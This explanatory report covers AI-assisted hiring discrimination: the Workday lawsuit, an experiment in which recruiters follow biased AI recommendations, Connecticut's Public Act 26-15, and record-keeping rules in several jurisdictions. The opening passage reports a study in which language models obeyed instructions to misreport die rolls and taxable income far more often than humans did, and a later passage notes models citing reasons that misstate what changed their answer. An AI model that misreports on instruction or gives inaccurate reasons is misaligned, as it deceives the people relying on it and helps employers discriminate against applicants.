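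Köbis and colleagues instructed human agents and four language models to cheat fully in the die-roll task and a task about declaring taxable income. The humans complied with about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. An employer who wants to reject women needs staff who will go along with it and keep quiet, and a model that complies this often would largely remove that obstacle.

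The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often. A ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the prompt, already stopped most of the cheating. But the five-year question contains no request that a model would recognise as improper. The die-roll task also involved at most 60 cents, and a false report could not make anyone lose a job. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

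### Recruiters who follow the recommendation

Many employers say that a model only advises and a person decides. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection that offers. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were White men, two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth candidate therefore had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, so they could control how biased the recommendations were.

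For well-paid jobs, participants picked mostly White candidates 49% of the time when they had no AI recommendations. That rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured White candidates and to 90% when it recommended only White candidates. It fell to 9% when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. In the moderate condition, participants' choices were almost exactly as biased as the recommendations, whose level of bias the researchers had set by testing real models.

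Participants who distrusted the AI were still strongly influenced by it. Among those who called its recommendations poor, the chance of selecting a White majority for well-paid jobs fell by 44.6 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

The four good candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. A recruiter with a clear favourite might resist its recommendation. The participants were online volunteers, and most had little or no hiring experience. But recruiters often have to choose between similarly qualified candidates, and a small bias then determines who gets an interview. A recruiter's approval can make the model's preference look like an independent human judgement.

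The recruiter's presence also lets the employer and the software vendor blame each other, since the employer can say it trusted the software and the vendor can say the recruiter decided.

### Whether the vendor is the employer's agent

Workday takes the second position. In its November 2026 filings, it describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far are about which claims can proceed, who can join them and what evidence each side must hand over.

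Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In January 2024, the court decided that Mobley had not alleged enough to treat Workday as an employment agency. In July, it accepted his alternative theory, that Workday was an agent. Proskauer (2024) reports that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage." Akin, another law firm, notes that the July ruling relied heavily on how much the tools allegedly decided by themselves.

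The theory would be harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. Workday sells software for screening applicants, but a company that sells access to a chatbot may not know that a customer is using it to reject people, and the customer wrote the question. The employer alone would probably have to answer for the result.

California law may hold vendors liable more directly. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let the plaintiffs suing Workday proceed under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that the Act makes an agent liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, applicants who live elsewhere may be able to sue under the Act too.

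The same ruling allowed a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that look like treatment and recovery. The judge did not decide whether Workday's tools do this. She also struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own applicants with the same procedures, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

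### What the Workday plaintiffs have been unable to get

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley pursue his age claim together with other applicants aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at this stage as low. Mobley only had to allege a "unified policy", which was the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. More than 15,000 applicants have joined.

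The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the evidence to test Workday's system. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled on two of their requests, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. This was so even though Workday had told the public in a fact sheet that it carries out such tests. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for their applicant data, but Workday did not have to produce that data either, because it had no right to demand it from the customers.

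The plaintiffs did win access to reports on Workday's own workforce. The magistrate judge thought these reports could be relevant to what the company knew about disparities, because Workday hires with the same tools. The reports are much less useful than the bias tests for finding out how the tools treat older applicants.

On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that employers typically do this once discovery is over, when the court looks at the evidence more closely. If Workday succeeds, members would have to sue individually. Bot Mutiny sets out its main arguments:

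- There is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.
- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would describe rejection whether or not the feature made it more likely. The argument about recruiters assumes that they judge independently. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly did not, though nobody has shown how closely Workday's customers follow its scores.

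The missing ages are a serious problem for comparing pass rates. A trait-swap test that changed only the graduation year would not need them, but an expert would need access to the tools as each employer had configured them. Judge Lin is due to hear Workday's motion on 9 March 2027.

### Connecticut's ban on blaming the technology

Under Connecticut's employment discrimination statute, the use of automated employment-related decision technology "shall not be a defense against a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice". Section 13 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) (Public Act 26-15, originally Senate Bill 5) added this rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026.

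The rule applies to employers and their agents. It stops an employer from defending itself against a complaint by saying that a model made the decision, though existing law probably didn't recognise that defence either. The woman who complains still has to prove discrimination, and the employer can still say that it rejected her because she seemed likely to leave. Courts will have to decide whether citing a model's "No" is legitimate support for that reason or amounts to the forbidden defence.

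Under Section 13, a court or the state's human rights commission may also consider anti-bias testing, including how recent and thorough it was, what it found and how the employer responded. This gives employers a reason to test their models, whereas under federal law they can be safer not knowing whether those models discriminate. Such evidence would also count against the employer that commissioned an audit, learned about the 60 women and carried on.

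Some descriptions of the Act are inaccurate. Mondaq quotes a version under which courts would consider a "lack of evidence" of testing, which would have put more pressure on employers that never test. The enacted section does not contain those words. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* (2026) says the Act provides for explanations to rejected applicants and appeals to a human, but the Act's sections on hiring technology require neither.

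### Whether the required records allow a rerun

The table shows how much of what an outsider needs for a rerun several laws make an organisation keep or disclose.

| Law | Model | Question | Application | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California employment rules | Unclear | Probably, for four years | Four years | Four years |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | No | No | Only rates for each group |
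| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Trade name | Only its purpose | Only types of data | No |
| US consumer credit rules | No | Probably, for 25 months | 25 months | Decision and main reasons |
| EU AI Act | Technical description | Depends on the logs | Depends on the logs | Depends on the logs |

California comes closest to requiring the records needed to check a model's decision. Since October 2025, its Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep an automated decision system's inputs and outputs for four years. Federal rules generally require employers to keep applications for only one year. A rejected applicant would not receive the California records automatically but could demand them in a lawsuit. The applicant's expert could then repeat the decision if the same version of the model was still available.

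New York City requires employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results, including a selection-rate ratio for each group. A rejected woman might first learn that she had a case from a published ratio of 0.60 for women. But the audit would not show whether the model had used her sex, and the law lets the employer keep using the tool whatever the ratio is.

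The city's law also covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, so an employer can decide for itself that its recruiters rely on the model too little for the law to apply. If the law is enforced, the penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one that broke the rules, but the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

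From October 2027, Connecticut employers are due to start telling applicants beforehand that they use such technology, what it is called, what it is for, and what kinds of personal data it analyses and how. An applicant who receives this notice would have her own résumé and the product's name, but not the wording of the question put to the model, the model's version or its answer. Employers can withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice rules.

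Colorado's law is broader than Connecticut's, according to Proskauer (2026). Colorado passed an earlier version in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. That version relied largely on impact assessments, in which an organisation describes a system's purpose, data and risks. An assessment can show that an employer thought about sex discrimination, but nobody could use it to reproduce a particular decision.

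US rules entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific main reasons, and official guidance says these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Employers mostly have no such duty. A lender can't safely copy the reasons a language model writes, since models have cited an applicant's debts when a sentence about religion changed the answer. The lender would itself have to rerun the application to check the reasons.

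Even an accurate reason may not expose a proxy. A 25-year-old who reads "length of credit history" on the notice learns which feature counted against her. She would need the model and data on other borrowers to find out whether the lender gave that feature more weight than its repayment records support.

The EU AI Act treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. It requires such systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

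An employer that turns a general-purpose model into a screening tool may count as the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. It would then have to write the technical documentation itself, including for the five-year question. The Act does not explicitly require the logs to contain every prompt and résumé, so their value to an applicant would depend on how the employer set them up.

The Act as adopted also allows outside testing. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has violated equality law, a public body that protects fundamental rights can ask the market regulator to organise a technical test. The regulator could then run altered résumés through the system. To learn what happened to a particular applicant, it would also need the original question and answer. An employer that kept its logs for only the minimum six months could already have deleted both.
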